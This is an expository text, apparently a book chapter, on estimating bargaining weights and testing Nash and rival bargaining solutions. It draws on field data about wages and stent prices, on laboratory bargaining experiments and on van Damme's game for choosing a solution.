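In *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics describe two siblings dividing an inheritance of 10 euros. If they went to court, lawyers' fees would take 7 euros, leaving one sibling with 2 euros and the other with 1. The symmetric Nash solution treats these amounts as fallbacks and gives the siblings 5.50 and 4.50. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings would instead agree on the 2 euros and 1 euro first, and then have only 7 euros left to fight over. A fight over the 7 might again leave them with 2 and 1, so they would agree on those amounts too. Repeating this argument leads to about 6.67 and 3.33, the same split as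 giving the first sibling a weight of 2/3 and setting both fallbacks to zero.

If the results of a court case grow in proportion to the inheritance, doubling the inheritance doubles every number in this example, whichever theory is right. Similarly, with equal weights and a fallback worth 40% of the money, player 1 would get $70 of $100 and $140 of $200. So a constant percentage split does not prove that the players have unequal weights.

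In such cases we can look for a change in one player's fallback that doesn't change the total. If player 1's fallback improves by $10, player 1's share rises by $5 with equal weights but by only $3 with a weight of 0.7, because with that weight player 1 was already getting $7 of the $10 in surplus that the better fallback replaces.

### A wrong guess about Ben's utility

If Ann and Ben split $100 equally, an analyst who assumes that Ann is risk neutral and Ben has square-root utility will give Ann a weight of 1/3, and might conclude that Ben is the stronger bargainer. But if Ben is in fact risk neutral too, the same split implies equal weights, and the 1/3 reflects only the analyst's mistake about Ben's utility.

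Giving Ben a fallback of $30 distinguishes the two explanations. He gets $65 if he is risk neutral and the weights are equal, but $73.47 if he has the square-root utility and Ann's weight is 1/3. Doubling the money doesn't distinguish them, because both predict $100 each. Nor does giving Ann the $30 fallback instead, because both then predict $65 for her. The analyst could also ask Ben to choose between gambles and sure sums before estimating any weight.

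A test can distinguish between rival explanations only if it changes something about which they disagree. More data of the same kind may not help.

### When nobody knows the utilities

The doubled-pie test works because we assumed linear utility. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, asked what we can learn without that assumption. Their observer sees how people divided various sums of money and knows that each would have received nothing without a deal. The observer knows nothing about their utility functions except that each extra dollar adds some utility, but less than the last.

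Under these conditions, and some technical ones, the observer can't tell the symmetric Nash solution from the egalitarian one or from maximizing the sum of utilities. All three make the same prediction, that when one player's money rises from one agreement to another, the other player's does too. Splits of $70/$30 and $120/$80 fit this prediction, as do $70/$30 and $140/$60. Splits of $70/$30 and $175/$25 contradict it, which refutes all three rules.

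The proof constructs utility functions that fit any data passing the test. At each observed split, the two players have the same utility and would gain the same amount of utility from an extra dollar. The equal utilities make the split egalitarian, and the equal gains mean that no transfer can raise the sum of utilities. Together, the two conditions mean that no transfer can raise the product either.

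Chambers and Echenique extend the result to weighted rules. We can see why it holds for a Nash product with the weights as exponents. Suppose equal weights explain the data when the players' utilities are u1 and u2. If we replace u1 with u1 raised to the power 3/7, weights of 0.7 for player 1 and 0.3 for player 2 explain the same data, because the exponent on the original u1 is then 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, equal to the exponent on u2. So we can't determine from the agreements, however many we collect, whether player 1's weight is 0.5 or 0.7.

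The rules are easier to tell apart if the disagreement payoffs vary and the observer can see them. When a player's disagreement payoff changes, a rule that maximizes the sum of utilities selects the same agreement unless that agreement now gives the player less than the disagreement payoff, while Nash's solution normally changes. For this case, Chambers and Echenique give a test of whether any increasing, concave utility functions could make every observed agreement the Nash solution for its own disagreement point.

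In most real negotiations, the fallbacks are unknown as well. *Learning from a Piece of Pie* (Chiappori, Donni and Komunjer, 2012) shows that Nash's solution can then explain any efficient agreement. We only have to suppose that the players' fallbacks were almost as good as what they agreed on. If the fallbacks were $69.99 and $29.99, every possible weight gives a split within a cent of $70 and $30.

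Chiappori and colleagues then make the theory testable by assuming that the fallbacks don't depend on the sum at stake, and that each player has some characteristic, such as age or education, that affects only that player's utility and fallback. Under these assumptions, Nash's solution implies that both players gain when the sum grows, and it limits how the split can respond to each player's characteristic. But any pattern of agreements that fits unequal weights also fits equal weights with different utilities, so evidence for Nash bargaining is not by itself evidence of unequal power.

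The observer can learn much more from a payment that matters only if the talks fail, such as strike pay. The payment changes a player's fallback but not how much either player values an agreement, so Chiappori and colleagues can work out both players' utilities and fallbacks from how the split responds. The method still works with unequal weights if the payment doesn't affect them. Alternatively, the observer may know one side's utility from other evidence. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that a large employer is risk neutral, and the observer can then infer from the agreements how risk averse the workers are.

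Chiappori and colleagues show that if strike pay matters only as a fallback, Nash bargaining is inconsistent with each player getting a percentage of the money that depends on strike pay but not on the size of the sum. Analysts can easily assume such a percentage by mistake in applied work. With linear utilities, the effect of strike pay on the percentage has to shrink as the sum grows, because $40 is a large part of a $100 dispute and a tiny part of a $10,000 one.

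### Wages and moving fallbacks

Economists have used Nash's solution and its weighted form to study wages, the prices retailers pay suppliers, and the payments insurers make to hospitals. Wages were one of the first applications. Chambers and Echenique cite a 1973 study by Hamermesh of union wage bargaining as a case in which it is natural to assume a disagreement payoff fixed at zero. If the union has a useful fallback, an analyst who makes this assumption will give the union too large a weight.

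Svejnar (1986), in *Bargaining Power, Fear of Disagreement, and Wage Settlements*, estimated a model of wages in US industry that includes both bargaining power and the fear or cost of disagreement. The distinction matters because a union that settles for a low wage may have little bargaining power or may have more to lose from a strike.

Wages can also rise because the surplus has grown. Svejnar, in *Employee participation in management, bargaining power and wages*, studied "parity codetermination" in postwar West Germany, a system that gave workers and shareholders equal representation on company boards. It appeared to raise earnings in iron and steel but not in coal mining. Svejnar found that the increase could be due to higher profitability instead of greater bargaining power. Suppose workers have a weight of 0.4 and no fallback, and the surplus grows from $100 to $150 per worker. Their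 pay rises from $40 to $60. An analyst who still thinks the surplus is $100 will wrongly conclude that their weight has risen to 0.6.

Measuring a fallback at the wrong time can mislead, even if the measurement is accurate. During a strike, the firm may hire replacement workers or run out of stock, and strikers may find temporary jobs or use up their strike fund. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, modelled these changes and found that the settlement wage depends largely on what the two sides would get in the long run.

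Suppose strikers receive $30 a day from a fund that will soon be empty, and they settle for $50 of a $100 daily surplus. If the long-run fallback is zero for both sides, this settlement fits equal weights. An analyst who uses the $30 as the workers' disagreement payoff will calculate their weight as only 0.29, and may then look for reasons why the union bargains poorly.

### What hospitals pay for stents

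The market for coronary stents, small metal tubes that hold heart arteries open, provides unusually good evidence on negotiated prices. In *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, Grennan (2014) used monthly data on the prices and quantities of every stent bought by 96 US hospitals from January 2004 to June 2007. Hospitals often paid different amounts for the same product. In September 2005, one of the two drug-coated stents cost an average of $2,508, with a standard deviation of $317. For an average-sized hospital, a difference of $317 per stent comes to more than $300,000 a year.

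Grennan estimates the weight in two stages. The first uses doctors' choices among stents at different prices to estimate how much a hospital values each one. These values are used to calculate each stent's added value, which is roughly the total gain, after costs, from having it available in addition to the others. The second stage assumes that the price equals the maker's cost plus a fraction of the added value. That fraction is the maker's weight.

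The second stage separates cost from the weight much as the doubled-pie test separates a fallback from the weight. A cost adds the same amount to the price at every added value, while the effect of the weight grows with added value, so Grennan can estimate the weight from how much prices rise as added value rises.

On average, makers captured between 31% and 36% of the added value, depending on the stent. Grennan attributes 79% of the variation in prices across hospitals to differences in bargaining ability and the rest to differences in added value.

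These numbers depend on an assumption about what would happen if a hospital and a maker failed to agree. Grennan assumes that the maker would earn nothing from that hospital, and that the hospital would use its other stents at the prices already agreed. Rival makers might instead have promised to supply the extra stents at cost, which would improve the hospital's fallback, or they might raise their prices once a competitor was gone, which would worsen it. Grennan judged that neither extreme matched the industry.

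For drug-coated stents, the average price is about $2,500, the cost about $1,100 and the added value about $4,300. With these figures, the maker's weight is $1,400 divided by $4,300, or 0.33. If the hospital's fallback were better by $1,000 per stent, the added value would be $3,300 and the weight would be 0.42. If the fallback were worse by $1,000, the weight would be 0.26.

The makers' costs are uncertain too, and Grennan reports how the average weight changes with them.

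| Assumed cost of a bare-metal stent | Assumed cost of a drug-coated stent | Makers' average weight |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 0.43 |
| $34 (Grennan's estimate) | $1,103 (Grennan's estimate) | 0.33 |
| $240 (lowest price in the data) | $1,540 (lowest price in the data) | 0.25 |

In every row, the hospitals have the larger weight, and Grennan's main conclusion, that some firms get consistently better deals than others, still holds. But the makers' weight is more than 70% higher in the first row than in the last, so 0.33 is only a rough estimate.

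It is also unclear what the weight measures. Grennan acknowledges that it could be "a measure of our ignorance", since it includes whatever the rest of the model doesn't explain. For example, Grennan estimates each hospital's preferences from its doctors' choices, but administrators negotiate the prices. If the administrators care more about money than the doctors do, the estimated weight will overstate the hospital's bargaining ability.

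Grennan gives two reasons to think that the weights measure something real. Which hospital and which maker are bargaining explains 65% of the variation in relative bargaining ability, which would be surprising if the variation were random noise. Hospitals also improved over time, and those with the worst deals improved fastest, as we would expect if they were learning to negotiate.

This is evidence against pure noise, but it is weaker evidence for skill, because a hospital with a better fallback than the model assumes would also get better prices year after year. One of Grennan's own findings suggests the second explanation. For bare-metal stents, each additional percentage point of market share that a hospital gave to a product was associated with about a 5% increase in its measured bargaining ability against that product's maker. Grennan explains that such discounts make sense only if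 administrators can influence which stents doctors use. An administrator who can move business to a rival has a better alternative to a deal, and in principle that alternative belongs in the disagreement payoff.

How the weight is interpreted matters in practice. An earlier study of the same market, *Price Discrimination and Bargaining* (Grennan 2011), simulated what would happen if all the hospitals bought stents together at uniform prices. Uniform prices reduced competition among the makers, so hospitals gained only if the group bargained better than about 70% of them did individually. If the weight reflects skill, the group might manage this by hiring the best negotiators, but if it reflects an administrator's influence over the doctors in one hospital, hiring that administrator may help very little.

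### Splitting what is left after the alternatives

In the stent market, a hospital's fallback depends on its deals with other makers. Bargaining networks model this kind of dependence. *An FPTAS for Bargaining Networks with Unequal Bargaining Powers* (Kanoria, 2010) considers people who each have several possible partners but can make only one deal. Each possible deal has a known profit. A person's best alternative is the most they could get by persuading somebody else to switch partners, which requires offering at least as much as that person gets now. When two people make a deal, each receives their best alternative, and they divide the remaining surplus in a fixed ratio.

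Suppose W, X, Y and Z stand in a line, and any two neighbours can earn $100 together. W deals with X, and Y deals with Z. W and Z are tough negotiators, and each gets two-thirds of any surplus shared with a neighbour. The solution gives X and Y $60 each, and W and Z $40 each.

We can check this from X's side. X's best alternative is to win over Y by matching Y's $60, which would leave X with $40. W has no other neighbour, so W's best alternative is zero. The surplus in their deal is therefore $60, of which W gets $40. X gets the other $20 plus the $40 its alternative is worth, for a total of $60.

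An observer who studied only W and X, and assumed that neither had a fallback, would give X a weight of 0.6, although X's true weight is 1/3. The observer mistakes X for the stronger bargainer because X has a second possible partner and W doesn't. If everyone divided surpluses equally, X would get $66.67, and the observer would infer a weight of 2/3 for X.

A solution also has to be stable, meaning that no two people could both do better by dealing with each other instead. Some networks have no stable outcome. For example, if any two of three people can split $100, the person left out can always offer one of the others a better deal. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a solution with unequal weights exists exactly when one with equal weights does. A solution always exists when deals are only possible between two separate groups, such as buyers and sellers.

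To approximate a solution, Kanoria's method first finds the most profitable set of deals and a stable way to divide the profits. It then repeatedly recalculates everyone's best alternative and moves each pair part of the way towards the required ratio, until the amounts almost stop changing. Someone estimating weights from a real network has to work backwards from the amounts to the weights, and so needs to know about deals that people could have made but didn't, because these determine their best alternatives.

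The ratio in this model can differ from pair to pair, so a person might get two-thirds of the surplus with one partner and a third with another. The model treats the best alternative as a disagreement payoff. If the outside-option principle applied instead, and the weights were equal, all four people in the line would get $50. The weights inferred from the same data can therefore depend on how an alternative is assumed to affect the talks.

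### Warning signs

Someone judging a proposed weight, whether for a prediction or for an award based on the parties' supposed strength, can look for the following.

1. The weight changes with the stakes. An analyst who overlooks player 1's $40 fallback will calculate a weight of 0.7 when there is $100 to divide, 0.6 when there is $200, and 0.52 when there is $1,000. The drift towards 0.5 suggests that a fixed fallback is missing from the model. If the drift remains after someone has measured the fallbacks, the assumed utilities may be wrong.
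2. One fact appears in two places. Whoever proposes the weight should list the facts behind it, such as a second job offer or a cautious temperament, and say whether each one also affects S or d. Using a fact twice requires a reason. Esteban and Sákovics have one, because their siblings could go to court again over whatever they had not yet divided.
3. Someone chose the weight after seeing the agreement. A perfect fit to one agreement is no evidence, since some weight would have fitted almost any other efficient split. A fair test is to estimate the weight from some agreements and use it to predict others, and then check whether it does better than equal weights.
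4. The weight depends on a number that nobody has measured. The analyst should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible fallbacks and costs. If the results fall on both sides of 0.5, the data do not show which player is the stronger bargainer.
5. The weight stays behind when the negotiator leaves. If a purchasing manager's skill explains a hospital's low prices, the manager's next employer should start to pay less. If the old hospital goes on getting the same prices under a new manager, the explanation is more likely to be its alternatives, its doctors or its rules for buying.

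## Testing the choice against laboratory bargaining

In the laboratory, researchers set both players' fallbacks and what each agreement pays, so an unmeasured fallback can't explain a surprising split. Experiments have tested Nash's axioms this way since the 1970s. When people know what each of them will earn, many split the money equally, even when Nash's solution would give one of them much more.

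### Dividing a dollar

In *Two-Person Bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen seated 60 male undergraduates in pairs, across a table from each other. Each student kept $1 for taking part, and a pair could earn more only by agreeing on how to divide the extra money. Ten pairs did each of the three versions of the task.

| Task | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|
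| Divide $1 | 50 cents each | 50 cents each | 50 cents each |
| Divide $1, but player 1 may get at most 60 cents | 50 cents each | 37.5 and 62.5 cents | 50 cents each |
| Divide 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to player 1 and 1 cent to player 2 | 60 and 30 cents | 60 and 30 cents | 40 cents each |

The first result fits efficiency and symmetry. The second fits IIA and contradicts the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The third contradicts scale invariance, which requires the players to divide the chips equally no matter how much a chip is worth to each of them.

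The second result is weaker support for IIA than it looks, because anyone who always splits money equally will ignore a cap of 60 cents, whatever they think about removing alternatives in general. A harder test would start from an unequal agreement and remove options that only one player liked.

Nydegger and Owen suggested that strangers in an unfamiliar situation fall back on a shared norm of fairness. If so, the 50-cent splits show that symmetry describes these students well, but not that holding out for 60 cents would have been irrational or that the norm is correct.

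### Bargaining over lottery tickets

This experiment treated money as utility, so a defender of Nash's solution could attribute the results to the players' unmeasured attitudes to risk. In *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), Roth and Malouf review their 1979 experiment, which avoided this problem by having players divide lottery tickets instead of money. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize, and otherwise got nothing. Because each player had only two possible outcomes, risk aversion could not affect the choice, and a player's percentage of the tickets was also that player's expected utility.

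Players communicated anonymously by computer. Some knew both prizes and others knew only their own. The last two columns show player 1's average percentage of the tickets minus player 2's.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
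| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

The Nash solution predicts a difference of zero in every case. Equal expected winnings would require a difference of 50 points in the last two rows, because player 1 would need 75% of the tickets and player 2 would get 25%. Players who knew both prizes ended up with differences between zero and 50 points.

Changing what the players knew about the prizes changed their agreements, even though S and d stayed the same, since both consist of chances of winning. So no rule that depends only on S and d can fit both columns. Adding a weight doesn't help, because a weight of 0.67 for player 1 would fit the 34.6 but would be badly wrong for players who knew only their own prizes.

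The players who knew only their own prizes seemed to respect scale invariance, but Roth and Malouf found another explanation in a new experiment with 184 games, in which players divided chips worth a few cents each. In some games the rules allowed player 1 up to 150 chips and player 2 up to 75, so each extra chip for player 2 meant two fewer for player 1. Scale invariance requires about 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2 in these games. Players who didn't know what the other's chips were worth instead took nearly equal numbers, with an average difference of 2 to 7 chips, apparently because they compared chips when they couldn't compare money.

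### Who knows about the larger prize

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested how bargaining depends on what each player knows about the prizes. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. An equal split of the lottery tickets would give them expected winnings of $10 and $2.50, while 20% for the first player and 80% for the second would give them $4 each. The experiment varied which players knew both prizes and whether they knew what the other knew.

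*Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) reports that agreements clustered around an equal split of the tickets, with a second cluster at a 20%–80% split only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Whether the $20 player knew both prizes made no such difference.

The talks failed most often, 33% of the time, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and didn't know that the $20 player was uninformed. The $5 player could then mistake the $20 player's honest doubt that the other prize was only $5 for a bargaining trick. When players were not told what the other knew, informed $5 players got better terms but failed to agree more often. These effects cancelled out, so asking for equal winnings neither raised nor lowered their average payoff, and we can't dismiss it as a simple mistake.

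An earlier experiment, which Roth also describes, stated the prizes in chips. Learning how many chips were in the other player's prize had little effect if the chips' value in money remained secret. Players could have argued for a larger share based on the number of chips, as others had done with dollars, but this argument seems not to have persuaded the other player.

### Teaching people what to expect

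Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, tested whether experience alone could sustain different agreements. Thirty students each played 25 games in which they bargained over lottery tickets. Half the students could win $40 and the other half $10. In two of the three groups, students unknowingly played their first 15 games against a computer program. The program pushed one group towards an equal split of the tickets and the other towards 20% for the $40 player and 80% for the $10 player. Students in the third group played against each other throughout.

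In the last ten games, everyone played against real people from their own group and could see how each opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15. When they reached agreement, the $40 players averaged 49.7% of the tickets in the first group, 27.3% in the second and 43.2% in the third. These differences did not fade over the ten games.

This is close to Schelling's notice reporting earlier $80/$20 splits. The students had the same prizes and moves in each group, but their learned expectations led them to different agreements, which then confirmed those expectations. Harsanyi's stronger standard, under which rational players ignore everything except the payoffs, doesn't describe these students. The experiment provides less evidence about arbitrary clues, because one split was equal in tickets and the other in expected money.

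### Hens, eggs and taxes

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested seven axioms and six solutions on 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all of them students. Each participant owned an imaginary chicken farm, and each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens. They could exchange chat messages and make as many proposals as they liked. Each egg earned its owner one euro cent or one yen. Everyone changed partners after each round.

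The farms also varied across the 12 versions of the task. A hen might lay one egg or two, a player might get 30, 60 or 90 hens if the talks failed, and a 66% tax might apply to one player's earnings above some limit. Both players could see all of this and calculate what any division would pay.

About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements used all 150 hens. Navarro and Veszteg count this as support for the efficiency axiom. Strictly, though, the pairs who failed to agree also violated it, since both players could have done better.

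**Symmetry.** When the two farms were identical, 44 of 51 pairs in Paris and 50 of 54 in Tokyo divided the hens equally. One Paris participant got 130 hens by persuading a partner that they could even things out later.

**Scale invariance.** In the next version, one player's hens laid two eggs each, and nothing else changed. Scale invariance still requires 75 hens each. Only 15 of 92 agreements split the hens this way, while 59 gave 50 hens to the player whose hens laid two eggs and 100 to the other, so that each got 100 eggs. Across the experiment, an extra egg per hen reduced a player's share by about 16 hens on average.

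Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), if two players with identical farms would agree on 75 hens each, a tax on one player's earnings above 75 should not change their agreement. With this tax, 80 of 86 agreements were still 75 hens each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicts 66 hens for the taxed player and 84 for the other, which no pair chose.

In two other versions, the tax was heavy enough to rule out the previous equal split of earnings. The taxed player then earned about 11 units less, as individual monotonicity suggests, although in Paris one of the two direct comparisons showed no clear difference.

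Rachmilevitch's result implies that no rule can satisfy all five of these axioms, and these participants violated scale invariance. But the tests of IIA have the same weakness as the 60-cent cap, because people who split earnings equally out of habit would pass most of them.

### Which solution comes closest

Navarro and Veszteg also compared the agreements with each solution's predictions. "Equal earnings" in the table means equal final payoffs, not the egalitarian solution's equal gains. The deal-me-out rule here gives equal earnings except as needed to keep a player from falling below the disagreement payoff.

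| Solution | Average distance from the agreements | Agreements that match it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43.0% |
| Egalitarian | 15.2 | 24.4% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 27.7% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 12.7% |
| Equal earnings | 20.6 | 45.5% |
| Proportional to disagreement payoffs | 23.0 | 19.3% |

A distance of 11.7 means a typical prediction was wrong by about eight hens for each player. Equal earnings ranked first by one measure and second to last by the other because its predictions were often exactly right but were far off when one player had a very good fallback.

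Deal-me-out could have succeeded for a reason unrelated to fairness, since players could leave at any time and take their fallback hens, so the outside-option principle might apply. But equally patient players following that principle alone would have divided the hens equally when one farm's hens laid two eggs. Most players equalized earnings instead, so we also need some pull towards equal earnings to explain the results.

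In one version of the task, deal-me-out and equal earnings both predicted 54 hens for the taxed player and 96 for the other, but fewer than 14% of agreements matched, which puzzled the researchers. The most common agreement, 45 and 105, is the Nash solution, but the players may have chosen it to avoid tax. With each hen laying two eggs, the taxed player's 45 hens earned exactly the untaxed limit of 90.

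The results don't seem to depend on the story about farms. Another 84 volunteers divided tokens instead of hens, with no mention of taxes, and the main findings were the same.

### Accepting less than the disagreement payoff

In five versions, the better-placed player would earn less under equal earnings than with no deal, yet some players in that position accepted equal earnings.

| Payoffs without a deal | Equal earnings | Better-placed player's loss | Agreements with equal earnings | Agreements that left neither player below d |
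|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 60 | 100 each | 17% | 44% | 47% |
| 90 and 30 | 75 each | 17% | 18% | 79% |
| 180 and 30 | 100 each | 44% | 24% | 48% |
| 180 and 30, with a tax on the better-placed player | 100 each | 44% | 14% | 63% |
| 180 and 30, with a tax on the other player | About 68 each | 62% | 0% | 82% |

In the third row, 20 pairs agreed to earn 100 per player. Each pair therefore earned 200, less than the 210 it would have received if the talks had failed.

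No weighted Nash solution can account for these agreements, because no weight can give a player less than the disagreement payoff. Roth had called individual rationality more elementary than efficiency, but the agreements in this experiment violated individual rationality more often than efficiency.

Navarro and Veszteg think people will accept a loss for the sake of equality if it is small enough. This fits the last row, where equality would have meant losing 62% of the fallback and nobody accepted it. But the size of the loss can't be the whole explanation, since the first two rows have the same percentage loss and very different results. In the first row, both players had 60 fallback hens, but one player's hens were better. In the second, one player had 90 fallback hens and the other had 30, which may have seemed more like a reason for unequal shares.

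The player with the worse fallback often pushed for equal earnings. That player opened by proposing an equal split in more than half of the agreements that gave someone less than their own fallback. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the player with the worse fallback had refused to earn less than the partner, even when the offer was better than no deal.

The amounts were small. A Paris player who gave up 44% of a fallback lost 80 cents. This doesn't show that a company would give up 44% of its fallback in a merger for the same reason.

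### How much a better fallback is worth

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) tested how much a player's terms improve when that player's disagreement payoff, the amount received if bargaining fails, is higher. They gave players unequal, randomly drawn disagreement payoffs that changed from game to game. Both players knew both payoffs and the sum to divide. Agreements responded to changes in the disagreement payoffs only about half as much as theory predicts.

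The weak response appeared both in Nash's game of simultaneous demands and in freer bargaining, in early and late rounds, and when the researchers moderately changed the stakes. Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard models cannot explain it, even with risk aversion, but that a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can explain the main results.

If this finding carried over to Ann's $40 fallback, she would get about $60 of the $100 instead of the $70 that Nash's solution predicts. An analyst who knew the fallback and assumed linear utilities would calculate her weight as 20/60, or one-third, and might conclude that she is a poor negotiator. If Ben had the $40 fallback instead, the analyst might conclude the same about him.

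With the chicken farms, when both players' hens laid one egg each and the fallbacks were 90 and 30 hens, the most common agreement was 100 and 50. The first player got only 10 of the 30 surplus hens, which again implies a weight of one-third. When both had fallbacks of 30, people from the same group nearly always split the hens equally, which implies a weight of one-half. The lower weight reflects a tendency towards equal totals, so modelling it as bargaining power will give bad predictions when the fallbacks change.

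### Looking for stronger bargainers

Navarro and Veszteg looked for unequal weights directly. For each agreement that left neither player below d, they calculated one player's share of the total gain, using a measure from Kalai. The most common share was 50%, and extreme shares were rare.

Because a single agreement reveals little about a weight, they also estimated how many extra hens each person tended to get across all rounds, after accounting for the farms. The most common estimate was zero, and an advantage or disadvantage of more than 10 hens out of 150 was extremely rare. They conclude that their data do not support extensive use of asymmetric solutions for bargaining without fixed rules.

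This is good evidence against assuming that some people are much better hagglers than others, but weaker evidence about the other reasons for unequal weights. Each student represented only one person, had the same five minutes as their partner, and was randomly assigned a farm. None of them faced a professional negotiator or urgently needed money. Unequal weights might still predict well when the players differ in these ways.

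### Labels that decide who gets more

An equal split may attract people because it is fair or because it is obvious. The survey *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* includes equal splits among the agreements that stand out because of their payoffs. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) tested whether people also follow clues unrelated to payoffs. They had 312 students at the University of East Anglia bargain over discs on a computer screen.

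Each disc was worth a stated number of pounds to whoever got it. Each player had a "base" on one side of the screen, and some discs were closer to one base than the other. Distance had no effect on the payoffs. The players had 90 seconds to claim discs, see each other's claims and change their own. Seventy-two pairs played the games below.

| Value of discs nearer each player | Could they split everything equally? | What the pairs did |
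|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | Yes | 99% split equally, and 85% took the nearer disc |
| £6 and £5 | No | In 58%, each took the nearer disc; in 39%, each took the farther one |
| £8 and £3 | No | In 39%, each took the nearer disc; in 35%, each took the farther one; 24% failed to agree |
| £4 and £6, in several discs | Yes | 79% split equally, and 12.5% followed the layout |
| £3 and £7, in several discs | Yes | 82% split equally, and none followed the layout |

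The £6 and £5 game is a real version of Peitler's problem, in which one of two identically placed players has to get more. The layout often determined who got more, much as Schelling thought an incidental clue could. It had much less influence when the players could split everything equally, and it barely helped when one disc was worth £8 and the other £3.

Players also didn't give up money to make their earnings equal. In another game, both could have earned £5 by leaving a £1 disc unclaimed. None of the 72 pairs did this, and 94% divided everything into £6 and £5. Roth and Malouf had found something similar. In one of their lottery games, one player could get at most a 60% chance of the larger prize and the other at most 30%, and both could get their maximum at once. The egalitarian solution would hold both to 30%, but 17 of 19 pairs chose 60% and 30%. These results are hard to reconcile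 with a rule that sacrifices one player's gains for equality.

Labels seem to matter more when people can't talk. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) found that labels had a powerful effect when players made claims without communicating. In a later experiment, Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) separated the effects of unequal payoffs and conflicts of interest. People still used labels to coordinate when payoffs were unequal, and the main obstacle was that the players preferred different outcomes.

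*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that players respond to such clues with team reasoning, asking "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" A player who reasons this way could accept the £5 disc because the layout gives the pair a quick way to agree, without believing that the other player deserves the £6.

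### Players who have earned a claim

Most of these experiments assigned roles at random, so neither player had done anything to deserve more. An arbitrator considering a weight for work or investment needs evidence from players who had done something to deserve more. Gächter and Riedl designed such an experiment in 2005. As Isoni and colleagues describe it, players' relative scores on a general knowledge quiz gave them a sense of "moral property rights", and the experiment tested whether this affected the bargaining. Isoni and colleagues avoided a quiz in their own experiment because it could give players a reason to think one of them deserved more.

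The players may be treating each other alike even if the quiz winner gets more than half, as long as either of them would get the larger share after winning.

People who produce the money together may still split it equally. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, pairs bargained over a surplus they had produced by performing a task. When the task was easy and the surplus was high, every pair agreed and most split the surplus equally. But talks failed more than three times as often after an easy task as after a hard one, and failures were especially common when the task was easy and the surplus was low. The explanation proposed in the title is overconfidence. If both players overestimate what they contributed, weights based on contribution may make agreement harder unless someone else measures the contributions.

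## When the two sides propose different solutions

Ann and Ben have to agree on a rule before they can use it to divide their $100. The relative utilitarian solution gives Ann $75 and Ben $25, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $61.80 and Ben $38.20. Both rules are scale invariant, and under both, swapping the players' positions swaps their shares, so each player can truthfully call the rule they prefer impartial. They have a reason to bargain over the rule because the choice shifts $13.20 between them.

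### A game of proposing solutions

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, modelled this dispute as a game in which each player names a bargaining solution. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit van Damme with introducing the idea that players may apply different notions of fairness to the same problem.

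1. Each player demands what their own solution would give them.
2. If the demands are compatible, the players get what they demanded.
3. If not, we remove from S every agreement that gives either player more than that player demanded. The players apply their solutions to what remains and make new demands.

Suppose Ann proposes Nash's solution and demands $66.67, while Ben proposes Kalai and Smorodinsky's and demands $38.20. Together they demand $4.87 more than is available. If we remove every agreement that gives either player more than they demanded, the Nash agreement remains, so by IIA Ann demands $66.67 again. But Ben's solution depends on each player's largest possible gain, and the removal shrinks his by a larger percentage than hers, so he now demands only $35.62. Repeating the process lowers his demand to $34.44, then $33.88, and it approaches $33.33.

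No other proposal would have helped Ben. Ann keeps demanding $66.67 as long as the Nash agreement remains in S, and Ben can remove it only by demanding less than $33.33, in which case he gets less. The same reasoning applies to Ann if Ben proposes Nash's solution. So if both propose it, neither can gain by switching.

If both propose the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Ann gets $61.80, but she can get $66.67 by switching to Nash's. Van Damme proved that, among the solutions players may propose, only Nash's is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that when both players propose it, neither gains by switching.

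The table also includes Ann's favourite, the relative utilitarian solution.

| Ann's proposal | Ben proposes Kalai-Smorodinsky | Ben proposes Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarian | $63.18 and $31.69 | $66.67 and $33.33 |
| Nash | $66.67 and $33.33 | $66.67 and $33.33 |

When each player insists on their favourite solution, both do worse than under Nash's solution, and $5.13 goes unclaimed. Ann first demands $75 and Ben $38.20. Once claims above these amounts are ruled out, the relative utilitarian solution gives Ann $63.18 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ben $31.69. These demands are compatible, so the game ends there. *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1999) points out that the procedure can be inefficient and proposes a modified version that leads to the same conclusions.

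### Which solutions the players may propose

Van Damme's result covers solutions that satisfy efficiency, scale invariance, symmetry and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity means that a player never does worse when the opponent becomes more risk averse.

This last condition excludes Ann's favourite, the relative utilitarian solution. Suppose Ben's utility is still the square root of his money up to $64, but money beyond that is worth almost nothing to him. This makes him more risk averse, yet Ann now gets about $61 instead of $75. The table shows the procedure's result when she proposes this solution, but van Damme's theorem doesn't apply to that solution.

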